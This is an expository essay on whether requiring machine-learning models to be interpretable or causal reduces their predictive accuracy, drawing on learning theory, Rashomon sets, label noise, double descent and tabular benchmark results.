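# Do Interpretable and Causal Models Predict Less Accurately? Model Constraints and Benchmark Scores

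## Interpretable models, causal models and how machine learning is scored

Supervised machine learning builds prediction rules from examples with known answers. A hospital, for instance, might have records of past patients and know which of them returned within a month. An algorithm finds a rule that predicts returns from the records, and the hospital applies that rule to new patients. Many of the most accurate rules are too complicated for a person to follow.

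Researchers in interpretable machine learning want algorithms to produce only rules that a person can read, while those in causal machine learning want only rules based on the causes of what is being predicted. Models that meet either requirement often rank below unrestricted models on public leaderboards. People have argued since at least 2001 over whether the restriction itself reduces accuracy or the comparisons are flawed.

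### How prediction is scored

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give the standard vocabulary in compact form. Each example is a pair: an input x (a patient's record, a photograph) and a label y (returned or not, cat or dog). The examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution D. The risk of a model h is the chance that it errs on a fresh draw:

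R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D

When the target is a quantity such as a price, the average size of the error replaces the chance of error. We can't compute the risk exactly because we don't know D, but we can compute the share of mistakes on a sample.

A learning method searches only within a model class, or hypothesis class, which is the set of all models it can return, such as all straight-line formulas or all neural networks of a given shape. The simplest way to choose a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the one in the class with the lowest error on the training data. The risk of that model has two parts. The approximation error is the risk of the best model in the class, and more data cannot lower it. The estimation error is the chosen model's additional risk, which arises because limited data led the method to pick a worse member of the class.

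ERM picks a model that does well on the training data, so the model's error there tends to be lower than its error on new examples. Researchers therefore hold some examples back and measure the model's error on those. If the held-out examples are random draws from the same source as the training examples, they form an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test set, and the error on them is a fair estimate of the risk on that source. It does not guarantee similar performance at another hospital, on next year's patients, or after someone deliberately changes one of the inputs.

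A leaderboard is a public table that ranks methods by their scores on a shared collection of datasets. Error rates from different datasets make a poor average, since 2% may be dismal on one and superb on another. Some leaderboards therefore borrow the Elo rating from chess. Each dataset serves as a match between every pair of methods, and the method with the lower error wins. If methods A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, the expected share of wins for A is

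E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

When two methods have equal ratings, the formula predicts that each will win half the time. A method with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. A method's rating rises when it wins more often than predicted and falls when it wins less often. The margin of victory does not affect the rating.

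### Models that a person can read

Interpretability has no agreed definition, and Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, doubt that anyone can settle on a single best one. They treat it as a constraint that varies with the field of use. The algorithm minimises

average training loss + C × (penalty for being hard to read)

and the constant C sets how much accuracy the analyst is willing to pay. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a case in which the penalty is simply the number of terms in the model. With the constant at 0.01, a further term gets in only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

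For tables, where each column means something by itself (age, blood pressure, number of past arrests), people mostly use a few types of interpretable model. A sparse linear model multiplies a handful of inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. Some are simple enough to work out with pencil and paper. Rudin reproduces a scoring system that estimates a released prisoner's risk of arrest within three years, using items and points chosen by an algorithm. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24, subtracts one for release at 40 or later, and has two more items of the same sort. A total of −1 means an estimated risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

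A small decision tree classifies cases with a short series of yes-or-no questions, and a rule list applies them in a fixed order. Another of Rudin's examples is a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else and has no other rules. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors.

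Linear models force every effect into a straight line, which is often absurd. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, to take an example from Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. A generalised additive model (GAM) allows for that. It has the form

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each f is a curve that the algorithm learns from the data and that an analyst can plot. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves out of many tiny decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error that the earlier ones left. It usually includes a few terms for pairs of inputs as well.

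Symbolic regression looks for an explicit equation. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) allows equations that combine the inputs using arithmetic, logarithms, exponentials and sines. There are far too many possible equations to check them all, so the software uses shortcuts such as genetic programming, which recombines the better candidates over many rounds. A model from one of these families is not necessarily easy to read. Zapata Gonzalez concedes that an equation can be so deeply nested that nobody can understand it.

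Photographs and text need other standards of interpretability. A classifier that used only five pixels would be sparse, but hardly anyone would call it interpretable. For such data, Rudin and colleagues favour neural networks that compare parts of a new case with stored examples, or networks that internally represent recognisable concepts separately.

An interpretable model can be read directly, whereas explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME leave a black box in place and run a second calculation to estimate which inputs drove its output. Rudin objects that the second calculation must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS, found race among its terms and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race could have entered the approximation through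 its correlation with age and criminal history, even if COMPAS did not use it. Explaining a black box afterwards does not reduce its accuracy, because its predictions stay the same. A loss of accuracy can arise only when the model itself is required to be interpretable.

### Models that use only causes

A structural causal model has one equation per variable:

Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the variable's causal parents, meaning its direct causes, and Uᵢ for noise, meaning everything the equation leaves out. An arrow from each parent to each child turns the equations into a graph. Here is a small one, about a lung disease:

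stained fingers ← smoking → lung disease → cough ← cold

Smoking is the disease's only parent. Cough is an effect of the disease, so it is an anti-causal feature in a model that predicts the disease. Such features can be excellent predictors, and doctors routinely rely on them. A cold does not cause the lung disease and by itself carries no information about it. But if a doctor already knows that the patient is coughing, learning that the patient has a cold makes the disease less likely, because the cold could explain the cough.

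The disease's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents, which here are smoking, cough and cold. A doctor who knows these three learns nothing more about the disease from the other variables, such as stained fingers, even though stained fingers correlate with it.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, this replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose that, without an intervention, 20% of smokers have the disease, and that 80% of people with the disease cough, compared with 20% of people without it. Then half of the smokers who cough have the disease, compared with about 6% of those who don't cough. A model that uses cough as an input can distinguish these two groups, while a model that uses only smoking, the causal parent, gives every smoker a 20% chance of having the disease.

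If all the smokers took a syrup that stops any cough, the model with cough as an input would predict 6% for each of them, although the true figure would still be 20%.

### Four kinds of model

A model can be readable without being causal, and vice versa, because readability concerns the model's form and the causal restriction concerns which inputs it may take. People easily confuse the two. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US Defense Department's research agency, lists "more structured, interpretable, or causal models" as a single strategy.

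| | All available inputs | Causal parents only |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque form | Neural network on every column: neither readable nor causal | Neural network on the parents: causal but not readable |
| Readable form | GAM on every column: readable but not causal | GAM or short equation on the parents: both |

Zapata Gonzalez trained models of all four kinds on data from a simulated factory. The task was to predict the energy consumed by a production batch, which depends only on batch size and productivity. The number of workers has no effect, but it rises and falls with batch size. Given every variable, symbolic regression returned a short, readable equation in productivity and the number of workers. A manager who trusted it might cut staff to save electricity. Given only the true causes, symbolic regression recovered nearly every term of the equation that had generated the data. A neural network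 given only those two causes also avoided relying on the number of workers, but nobody could have read off how it used its inputs. Zapata Gonzalez supplied the correct causal graph in advance, which is seldom possible in real applications.

### The dispute since 2001

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the argument its classic form in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), which divided data analysts into two groups. Data modellers, by his estimate 98% of statisticians, assume that an equation of a known type produced the data, and they estimate its coefficients. Algorithmic modellers treat the source of the data as unknown and judge a model by its predictions on test data. Breiman sided with the algorithmic modellers and accepted that their models would be less simple, writing that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called this conflict between accuracy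 and simplicity the Occam dilemma.

Breiman compared single decision trees with random forests, which combine the votes of 50 or 100 trees. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The forest made fewer errors on all ten of his datasets, but the size of its lead varied widely. On letter recognition, the error fell from 12.4% to 3.4%. On the diabetes data, it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%, so choosing the interpretable tree would have meant little loss of accuracy.

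Two comments printed with Breiman's essay anticipated much of what followed. David Cox pointed out that people often need predictions "under quite different conditions from the data", such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Brad Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less effort into tuning "the dull old standard".

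DARPA asserted "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. Gunning (2016) illustrated it with a chart of accuracy against explainability in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides that introduced DARPA's programme to applicants. The chart places deep learning high on accuracy and low on explainability, and decision trees the reverse. The slide is labelled "notional", and the chart is not based on measurements. Gunning and Aha later reprinted it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* and wrote more cautiously that there "seems to be" such a tension.

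Rudin took the chart as proof of how little anyone had checked, and called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The chart's axes have no units, and a real version might well have compared a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, and Rudin and colleagues grant that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy. Rudin has since argued that by "simple" Breiman seems to have meant linear models and trees from CART, his own 1984 algorithm, which chooses its splits by rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree. If so, Breiman's table shows how far CART trailed the random forest, but not how well the best small tree would have done.

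### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Much of the quarrel persists because the two sides compare different things. A version that somebody could measure takes a restricted model g and an unrestricted model h, trains both on the same examples with the same effort at tuning, and scores both with the same metric. On a test distribution T the gap is then

gap(T) = R_T(g) − R_T(h)

where R_T is the risk on T. Equal effort meets Efron's complaint, and it also rules out a contest between a careless tree and a carefully tuned forest. The metric should be in units of error, because a rank does not reveal whether the loser missed by a tenth of a point or by ten points. Cox's objection bears on the choice of T, which can be an i.i.d. test set, data from a new setting, or the results of an intervention. The smokers show how much hangs on that choice, since dropping the cough from the model worsens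 the predictions in the clinic and improves them once everybody has taken the syrup.

The accuracy lost to each of the two restrictions also needs to be measured separately. Researchers can measure the loss from requiring readability by replacing a neural network with a GAM on the same inputs, and the loss from using only causes by removing the non-causal inputs from the original network.

Interpreting results can help people improve their data, a benefit that Rudin considers decisive but that comparisons on equal data leave out. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the significant gains came when the team interpreted its results and corrected the faults it found in the data. A benchmark with fixed data measures the models but not the improvements that come from people's work with them.

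## What restricting the model class does to error

One argument that readable models must be less accurate needs no experiment. An analyst who may choose any model may also choose a readable one, so the best readable model cannot beat the best model overall. If H is the full model class and H_I is the part of it that people can read, then

lowest risk in H_I ≥ lowest risk in H

The argument is sound, and it applies to any restriction, including a ban on non-causal inputs. But it concerns the best model in each class, and nobody knows which one that is. In practice, an algorithm picks a model using limited data, and the one it picks from the smaller class can be more accurate than the one it picks from the larger class.

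### What follows from the inequality

Dziugaite and colleagues used the inequality to study what happens when someone insists on interpretability. They leave the word undefined. They assume only that somebody has sorted the models in H into readable and unreadable ones without looking at the training data. If H contains neural networks of various depths, H_I might contain those without a hidden layer, which are linear models. If H contains decision trees, H_I might contain the short ones. The learning method then applies ERM to H_I instead of H. (In practice, people often judge readability after seeing the fitted model, a case that Dziugaite and colleagues leave open.)

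Two results follow directly. The restriction cannot lower the approximation error, because that is what the inequality says. Nor can it lower the training error that ERM achieves, because the same reasoning holds for errors on the training data. Neither result settles the risk of the model that ERM returns. If ERM picks g from H_I and h from H, then

R(g) − R(h) = (rise in approximation error) − (fall in estimation error)

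The first term is never negative. The second is often positive, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the training data well by chance.

The estimation error is at most 2G, where G is the largest difference between training error and risk for any model in the class. The model ERM chooses has a risk at most G above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best model in the class, whose training error is at most G above its risk. Removing models from the class can lower G but never raise it.

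How large G can be depends on the flexibility of the class. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the class can reproduce every possible labelling. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3: a line can separate any subset of three well-placed points from the rest, but no arrangement of four points allows this. With n training examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

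G ≤ constant × √((VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / n)

Four times as much data therefore halves the bound, if δ stays the same. H_I never has a larger VC dimension than H.

If there are far more examples than the VC dimension of H, ERM finds a nearly optimal model in each class, so only the approximation errors matter. The restriction then lowers accuracy if no good model in H is interpretable, but barely changes it if H_I also contains a good model. With less data, ERM may choose a poor model from H, and the restriction can improve accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible, so published findings of lower and of higher accuracy from interpretable models can both be right.

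When data are plentiful, the question is whether any model in the Rashomon set, the set of nearly best models, is readable. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) also frames the trade-off this way. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) gives a partial answer for models that combine simple rules from a fixed family with finite VC dimension. For any target, either the combinations cannot approximate it, or they can but no fixed depth is enough for every desired accuracy, or one fixed depth is enough. In the last case, a depth limit need not reduce accuracy, although the required depth may still be more than a person can follow.

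A smaller class does not guarantee a smaller estimation error, because 2G is only an upper bound. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a class contains a nearly perfect model, the bound can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Suppose H has a capacity of 100 and contains such a model, while H_I has a capacity of 10 and contains none. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the bound is 100/10,000 = 0.01 for H and √(10/10,000) ≈ 0.03 for H_I. The restriction then raises the approximation error and may also raise the estimation error.

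### An example with two inputs

A small regression problem shows the two kinds of error trading off. Let

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the noise is normal with variance 1 too. The risk is the average squared error, which no model can get below 1. The full class contains all linear formulas in x₁ and x₂, and the restricted class contains those that use x₁ alone. The method is least squares, which is ERM for squared error.

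Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact expected risk in this setting. If the model keeps p inputs, and n is at least p + 2, it is

(1 + sum of the squared coefficients of the dropped inputs) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

Breiman and David Freedman derived this formula in 1983. The first factor is the approximation error, and the second is the inflation from estimating p coefficients. If b₂ = 0.1, dropping x₂ raises the approximation error by b₂² = 0.01, regardless of the amount of data. It also leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate, which lowers the error by about 1/n.

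| Training examples | Risk with both inputs | Risk with x₁ only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.043 | 1.031 | −0.012 |
| 103 | 1.020 | 1.020 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 1.011 | +0.009 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 1.010 | +0.010 |

The restricted model leaves out an input that matters, but it still predicts better than the full model with 50 examples, though worse with 1,000. The break-even point, n = 3 + 1/b₂², depends heavily on how much the dropped input matters. It is 7 examples if b₂ is 0.5 and 10,003 if b₂ is 0.01. The value of b₁ doesn't affect the break-even point because both models have to estimate b₁.

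Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses a similar example to argue that the true model is not always the best one for prediction. Shmueli splits the expected squared error into the noise, the squared bias (the error that comes from having the wrong formula) and the variance of the estimates. A researcher who wants to explain something tries to remove the bias. One who wants to predict it can accept some bias in exchange for a larger cut in variance. Shmueli quotes a general condition from Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), under which a linear model that leaves out q inputs predicts better than the true one:

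q × noise variance > sum, over the training examples, of (what the dropped inputs add that the kept inputs cannot reproduce)²

In the example above, the left side is 1 and the right side is about 0.01n, so the smaller model wins up to about 100 examples. (The exact answer was 103 because Belkin and colleagues average over random inputs, while this condition takes the inputs as given.)

The condition also implies that noisier data and correlated features favour the smaller model. A noise variance of 4 would move the break-even point to about 400 examples. A correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂ would instead move it to about 526, because x₁ would then account for most of the variance in x₂.

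The result matters for causal models as well as interpretable ones. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the only causes of y. With 50 examples, the equation that includes both causes predicts less accurately than the one that omits a cause. A causal model can therefore lose accuracy by including a weak cause, in addition to any accuracy it loses by ignoring the effects of y. For this reason, Shmueli warns against treating predictive success as evidence that a model is true.

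### Penalties instead of restrictions

The gain at 50 examples depends on knowing which input to drop. An analyst who dropped x₁ instead, with b₁ = 1, would have a risk of about 2. Belkin and colleagues show that the results are different when nobody knows which inputs to drop. One of their simulations has 40 training examples and 100 inputs, and the inputs together account for 25 times as much variance as the noise. The noise variance is 0.04, and a model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1.04.

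Their formula gives a risk of about 26 for a model that uses 38 inputs chosen at random. That is far worse than always predicting zero, because 40 examples are barely enough to estimate 38 coefficients. But a model with all 100 inputs has a risk of only 0.67, lower than that of any model with 40 or fewer random inputs. With more inputs than examples, infinitely many formulas fit the training data perfectly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients. This preference constrains the large model. Statisticians call the fall in error past the peak "double descent".

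Analysts can also add such a preference deliberately, as in ridge regression, which minimises the training error plus a penalty on large coefficients. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that with the best penalty strength, a larger model is never worse than a smaller one. Their proof covers linear models built on random combinations of uncorrelated inputs with equal variances. Much of the apparent benefit of a small class may therefore come from comparing it with a large class that had too weak a penalty.

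Their proof does not cover an analyst who knows that x₂ in particular is weak. But instead of dropping x₂, that analyst can do better by estimating its coefficient and shrinking the estimate towards zero. The error due to x₂ is about 1/n if the coefficient is estimated without shrinkage, b₂² if x₂ is left out, and b₂²/(1 + nb₂²) with the best amount of shrinkage. For 50 examples, these are 0.020, 0.010 and 0.007. For 1,000, they are 0.0010, 0.0100 and 0.0009. Shrinkage gives the lowest error in both cases, although in practice the analyst would have to choose its strength from data and would lose some of the advantage.

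Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues in general for this approach of using a very flexible model class with a soft preference for simple models, and calls hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable. In one experiment, Wilson fitted polynomials to three regression problems of different complexity, using training sets of various sizes. A second-order polynomial was too rigid for the complex problems, and an ordinary 15th-order one did badly with little data. A 15th-order polynomial with heavier penalties on the higher powers matched or beat both on every problem at every training set size.

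Wilson also objects to bounds based on the VC dimension, because they penalise a class for everything it could fit. Large neural networks can fit random labels, yet they often predict well on real data. Other bounds replace the size of the class with the weight the analyst gave to the chosen model before seeing the data. Wilson cites one such bound for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, which guarantees an error of at most 16.6% with 95% confidence.

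Penalising complexity is a much older idea than deep learning. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that theory alone cannot identify the right model class before learning begins. Structural risk minimisation postpones that choice. The analyst defines a sequence of ever larger classes, and the method balances training error against a penalty that grows along the sequence.

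Rudin's formula for interpretable learning has the same form, with a penalty for being hard to read. But the penalty that gives the best accuracy may be too weak to make a model readable. Wilson's penalised polynomial, for example, generally keeps all 16 coefficients, even the small ones. Because a well-tuned opaque model can have the same advantage on small datasets as a simple one, that advantage is a weak argument for readable models, though it is a real argument against carelessly tuned large ones.

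### The cost of searching for a readable model

The discussion so far has assumed that the method finds the model with the lowest training error. Real algorithms often don't, and the extra error that results is called the optimisation error. Requiring a model to be readable can increase this error even when the class of readable models contains a perfect one.

Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a standard result about logical rules. Suppose that a hospital records d yes-or-no facts about each patient, and that a rule of this form predicts every return correctly:

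(lives alone AND over 75) OR (diabetic AND missed a check-up) OR (smoker AND two earlier stays)

Computer scientists call this a 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula. It is easy to read, and data from a modest number of patients contain enough information to identify a good one. But no algorithm can reliably find one in time polynomial in d unless NP = RP. That would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems that seem intractable.

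Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sketches the proof. It starts from the hard problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. For each point, the proof creates a positive example in which every fact is true except the one for that point. For each link, it creates a negative example in which the facts for both ends are false.

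If a valid colouring exists, some 3-term formula fits all the examples. Its red term requires every fact whose point is not red, and the other two terms work the same way. A red point's example satisfies the red term. A link's example satisfies no term, because its two ends have different colours and each term requires the fact for at least one of them. Conversely, any 3-term formula that fits the examples yields a valid colouring. A fast method for learning these formulas would therefore also be a fast method for colouring networks.

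The difficulty disappears if the answer may take another form. Every 3-term formula is equivalent to a long list of conditions joined by AND, each of the form "u or v or w", with one item taken from each term. An algorithm can write down all (2d)³ possible conditions, or 64,000 for 20 facts, and then delete every condition that some returning patient violates. The algorithm runs quickly and the remaining list fits the training data perfectly, but it may have thousands of conditions. The larger class also needs more data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The number of examples that guarantees a good result grows with d³ instead of d.

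Here both classes have zero approximation error, and the readable class has the smaller estimation error. The readable class should therefore be the better choice if computing time is unlimited, but the unreadable one may be the only practical choice if it is limited.

Allowing more terms does not help. *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (2019) traces the difficulty to formulas with only two terms. Servedio reports that even when a two-term formula is always right, no fast algorithm can always find a formula of up to 100 terms that is right 51% of the time, again unless NP = RP. Similar results hold for decision trees under a different assumption, and they lend some support to Rudin's suspicion that the trees in Breiman's comparison did badly because CART failed to find the best ones.

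Allowing a larger model class does not always let a fast algorithm learn from few examples. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs learning problems with a VC dimension of 1, which can be learned from a handful of examples if computing time is unlimited. Assuming that NP-complete problems take exponential time, the paper proves that fast algorithms need far more examples, even when they may return a model of any form.

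All these results concern the worst case as problems grow. Software may still find an excellent short rule for a particular hospital's data table.

### Why the inequality does not predict a ranking

The inequality applies only when one class lies inside the other, which is seldom true of the models on a leaderboard. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard for predictions from tables that started with 16 kinds of model, including boosted trees, neural networks, linear models and the EBM. Linear models are a subset of neural networks, but not of random forests. A forest's predictions move in steps, so no forest can reproduce a sloping line exactly. If the true relationship is such a line, the linear model has a lower approximation error than the forest. The EBM comes closer to being a restricted version of general boosted trees, because its curves are sums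 of small trees and general boosted trees can build much the same shapes.

The entries also involve more than plain ERM. Erickson and colleagues try up to 200 random settings besides the default for most kinds of model, choose among them using held-out data, and average several trained copies. Deep learning methods caught up with boosted trees when they had more time and the software averaged models with different settings. A longer search does not change what a single neural network can represent, so differences in model class cannot explain the improvement.

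Some entries also use information from outside the dataset. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tabular foundation model, a network that learns from many tables in advance and then predicts on a new one without retraining. The model has about 400 million parameters, and Google Research trained it entirely on artificial tables that a program generated from random structural causal models. On a new task, it takes the labelled and unlabelled rows together as input and predicts the missing labels.

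ERM would do very poorly with a class that large and only a few thousand rows. But TabFM has learned from its earlier training which answers are more likely, much as if someone had told the analyst in the two-input example that b₂ was probably small. On TabArena's 38 classification datasets, Kong and colleagues report an Elo rating of 1769 for TabFM and 1437 for RealMLP, a tuned neural network that learns each dataset from scratch. TabFM's typical error is about 18% lower. On the 13 regression datasets, its Elo lead is larger, at 432 points, but its typical error is only 4% lower. Neither model is readable, so readability cannot explain the gap.

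In another version, TabFM-Auto, a language model writes new input features for each dataset while TabFM's parameters stay the same. This raises the classification rating from 1769 to 1941 and cuts the typical error by a further 4%. An analyst could give the same features to a GAM, so this part of the lead does not depend on using an uninterpretable model.

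## Why accurate simple models often exist

When data are plentiful, banning unreadable models reduces accuracy only if every readable model is clearly less accurate than the best model overall. The main argument that this is uncommon starts from Breiman's observation that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If a dataset has many good models, at least one may well be simple.

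### How many good models there are

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, turned the observation into something measurable. Let L̂(f) be the error of model f on the training data, and let f̂ be the model in class F with the lowest training error. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

If the best model errs on 20% of the training cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set:

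ratio = (number of models in the Rashomon set) / (number of models in F)

For infinite classes, volumes replace the counts. The "true" Rashomon set uses the risk instead of the training error, so nobody can compute it.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1–3% of accuracy as a typical tolerance for including a model in the Rashomon set. Like several other recent papers, it adds a complexity penalty to the error before deciding which models are nearly best. The penalty makes it easier for simple models to qualify, so such a set may contain them partly because of how it is defined.

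### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova and colleagues take a simple class F₁ that lies inside a complex class F₂, such as single trees inside sums of trees. One of their theorems assumes that both classes are finite, that the loss never exceeds b, and that at least one simple model has a risk within γ of the best risk in F₂. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

lowest training error in F₁ ≤ lowest risk in F₂ + γ + b√(log(1/ε) / 2n)

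An analyst who searches only F₁ will therefore find a model that fits the n training examples nearly as well as the best complex model would predict new ones. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which simple model is good. But the theorem assumes that a good simple model exists, which is the point in dispute.

A further theorem derives the existence of a good simple model from the ratio r, the share of models in F₂ that are good. Suppose the N simple models were a random sample from F₂. The chance that none of them is good is then about (1 − r)^N. With 100,000 simple models, a ratio of 0.0053% is enough to guarantee a good one with 99% probability. With 1,000, the ratio has to be 0.53%.

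Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, and their last theorem replaces the assumption that they are with two others. The first is that the losses of two models within δ of each other differ by at most Kδ on any example. The second is that every good complex model has a simple model within δ of it. Under these assumptions, if one can pick n good complex models that all lie more than 2δ apart, there are at least n good simple models. A larger Rashomon set can contain more complex models spaced this far apart, so the theorem can guarantee more good simple ones.

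The argument depends mainly on the requirement that every complex model have a simple model nearby. Since this includes the best complex model, some simple model has a training error at most Kδ higher, however small the Rashomon set is. The size of the set matters more when simple models are sparse. A large set may contain wide regions in which every model is good, and even sparse simple models will probably include one that falls in such a region. A large set does not help if no simple model is close to the good ones.

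### Similar scores as a sign

Semenova and colleagues tested whether large Rashomon sets occur alongside accurate simple models, using 38 classification datasets from the UCI repository. They trained five types of model on each dataset: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees, and support vector machines with curved decision boundaries. Because they could not measure the Rashomon set of all five types together, they estimated the Rashomon ratio for decision trees seven levels deep, sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data. They counted a tree as good if its error was within five percentage points of the lowest error achieved by any of the five methods.

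On the datasets with the largest ratios, the training results of all five methods were within about five points of each other, and training and test results also differed by no more than about five points. The simpler methods, logistic regression and CART, performed about as well as the others.

Those "large" ratios were only about 10⁻³⁸ to 10⁻³⁷ per cent. At the upper figure, the random-sample theorem would require about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models, but with 20 yes-or-no features there are at most about 3 × 10¹¹ trees three levels deep. The theorem concerns the true ratio, not the one on the training data, but the gap is enormous. Chance alone can't explain why the simple methods did well. They must have been good approximations to the complex ones, which is what the last theorem assumes.

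The ratio is also awkward to use because it changes with the model class and the tolerance. Semenova and colleagues warn that decision trees may be a poor proxy when the data are images. In linear least-squares regression, the ratio depends only on the inputs, so it is the same whether those inputs predict the outcome perfectly or not at all.

They therefore suggest an easier check, which is to run several different methods and look for a simple model if the scores are about the same. This is sensible advice, but similar scores do not prove that the set is large, since all the methods might have missed the same pattern. Five points is also a generous margin. In Breiman's diabetes data, the single tree scored 1.1 points below the forest, a gap that this margin would hide.

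### What noise does

Noise in the outcome is the usual explanation for why so many models perform nearly as well as the best one. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on whether they happen to find a job, which the data doesn't record in advance.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose that someone flips each label with probability ρ, where ρ is below one half. A model with risk R(f) on the original labels then has the risk

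R_ρ(f) = (1 − 2ρ) R(f) + ρ

With ρ = 0.2, a complex model's error rate rises from 10% to 26%, and a simple one's rises from 15% to 29%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so an analyst with a tolerance of three points would now count both as good. The order stays the same, though, and with unlimited data the complex model is still more accurate.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe what happens when data are limited:

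1. Noise makes the loss more variable. For a model with risk R the variance is R(1 − R), which rises from 0.09 to 0.19 for the complex model above.
2. More variance means worse overfitting. With M models in the true Rashomon set and loss variance of at most σ², the main term in the bound on the difference between risk and training error is √(2σ² log(M/δ) / n), where δ is the chance that the bound fails.
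3. The analyst sees poor results on held-out data and switches to a simpler class. In a simulation with CART on four datasets, the best tree depth fell as the noise rose.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly best, so there is a better chance that an even simpler model will do.

The proof of the last step covers full decision trees on yes-or-no features. It assumes that every leaf (endpoint) of every good tree gets clearly more training cases right than wrong, and that some features are too weak to yield a good tree alone. Under these assumptions, each extra level adds bad trees faster than good ones. Calculations with trees and sparse linear models on 19 datasets showed the same pattern.

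That step proves less about accuracy than it seems to, because "nearly best" means close to the best model in the smaller class, which may itself be poor. The share of nearly best models can also rise simply because the class has shrunk. Accuracy improves because the analyst's switch to the smaller class reduces estimation error by more than it increases approximation error. As in the two-input example of the previous section, noise extends the range in which the simple model is more accurate, but with enough data the complex model will still predict better if it is really the better model.

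Semenova and colleagues also tested whether noise enlarges the set of nearly best models when the model class stays fixed. They took 12 datasets, flipped up to 25% of the labels, and listed every nearly best sparse tree of depth 4, repeating this 25 times at each noise level. On average, the number of such trees rose with noise. They concede that the evidence linking noise to larger sets is mostly experimental.

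How much simpler should a model become? Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, have an exact answer for methods that minimise the error rate plus λ times the model's size. Training on noisy labels is, on average over the possible flips, equivalent to training on the original labels with the penalty

λ / (1 − 2ρ)

This follows from the formula for R_ρ, because noise shrinks every difference in error but leaves the penalty unchanged. With λ = 0.01 and 30% of labels flipped, the effective penalty is 0.025, so an extra leaf must cut the error on the original labels by 2.5 percentage points instead of one. On recidivism and credit data, the best trees lost leaves roughly as the formula predicts, while their accuracy on cleaner test data hardly changed.

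The result holds only if every case has the same flip probability. Real noise is rarely this uniform, and when it falls mostly on one group of people, the simple formula no longer applies.

### Where the labels are almost certain

Rudin puts image recognition and language in a separate category of non-noisy problems (a photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair) and accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. The argument from noise is therefore not a reason to expect an accurate, small, readable model for photographs.

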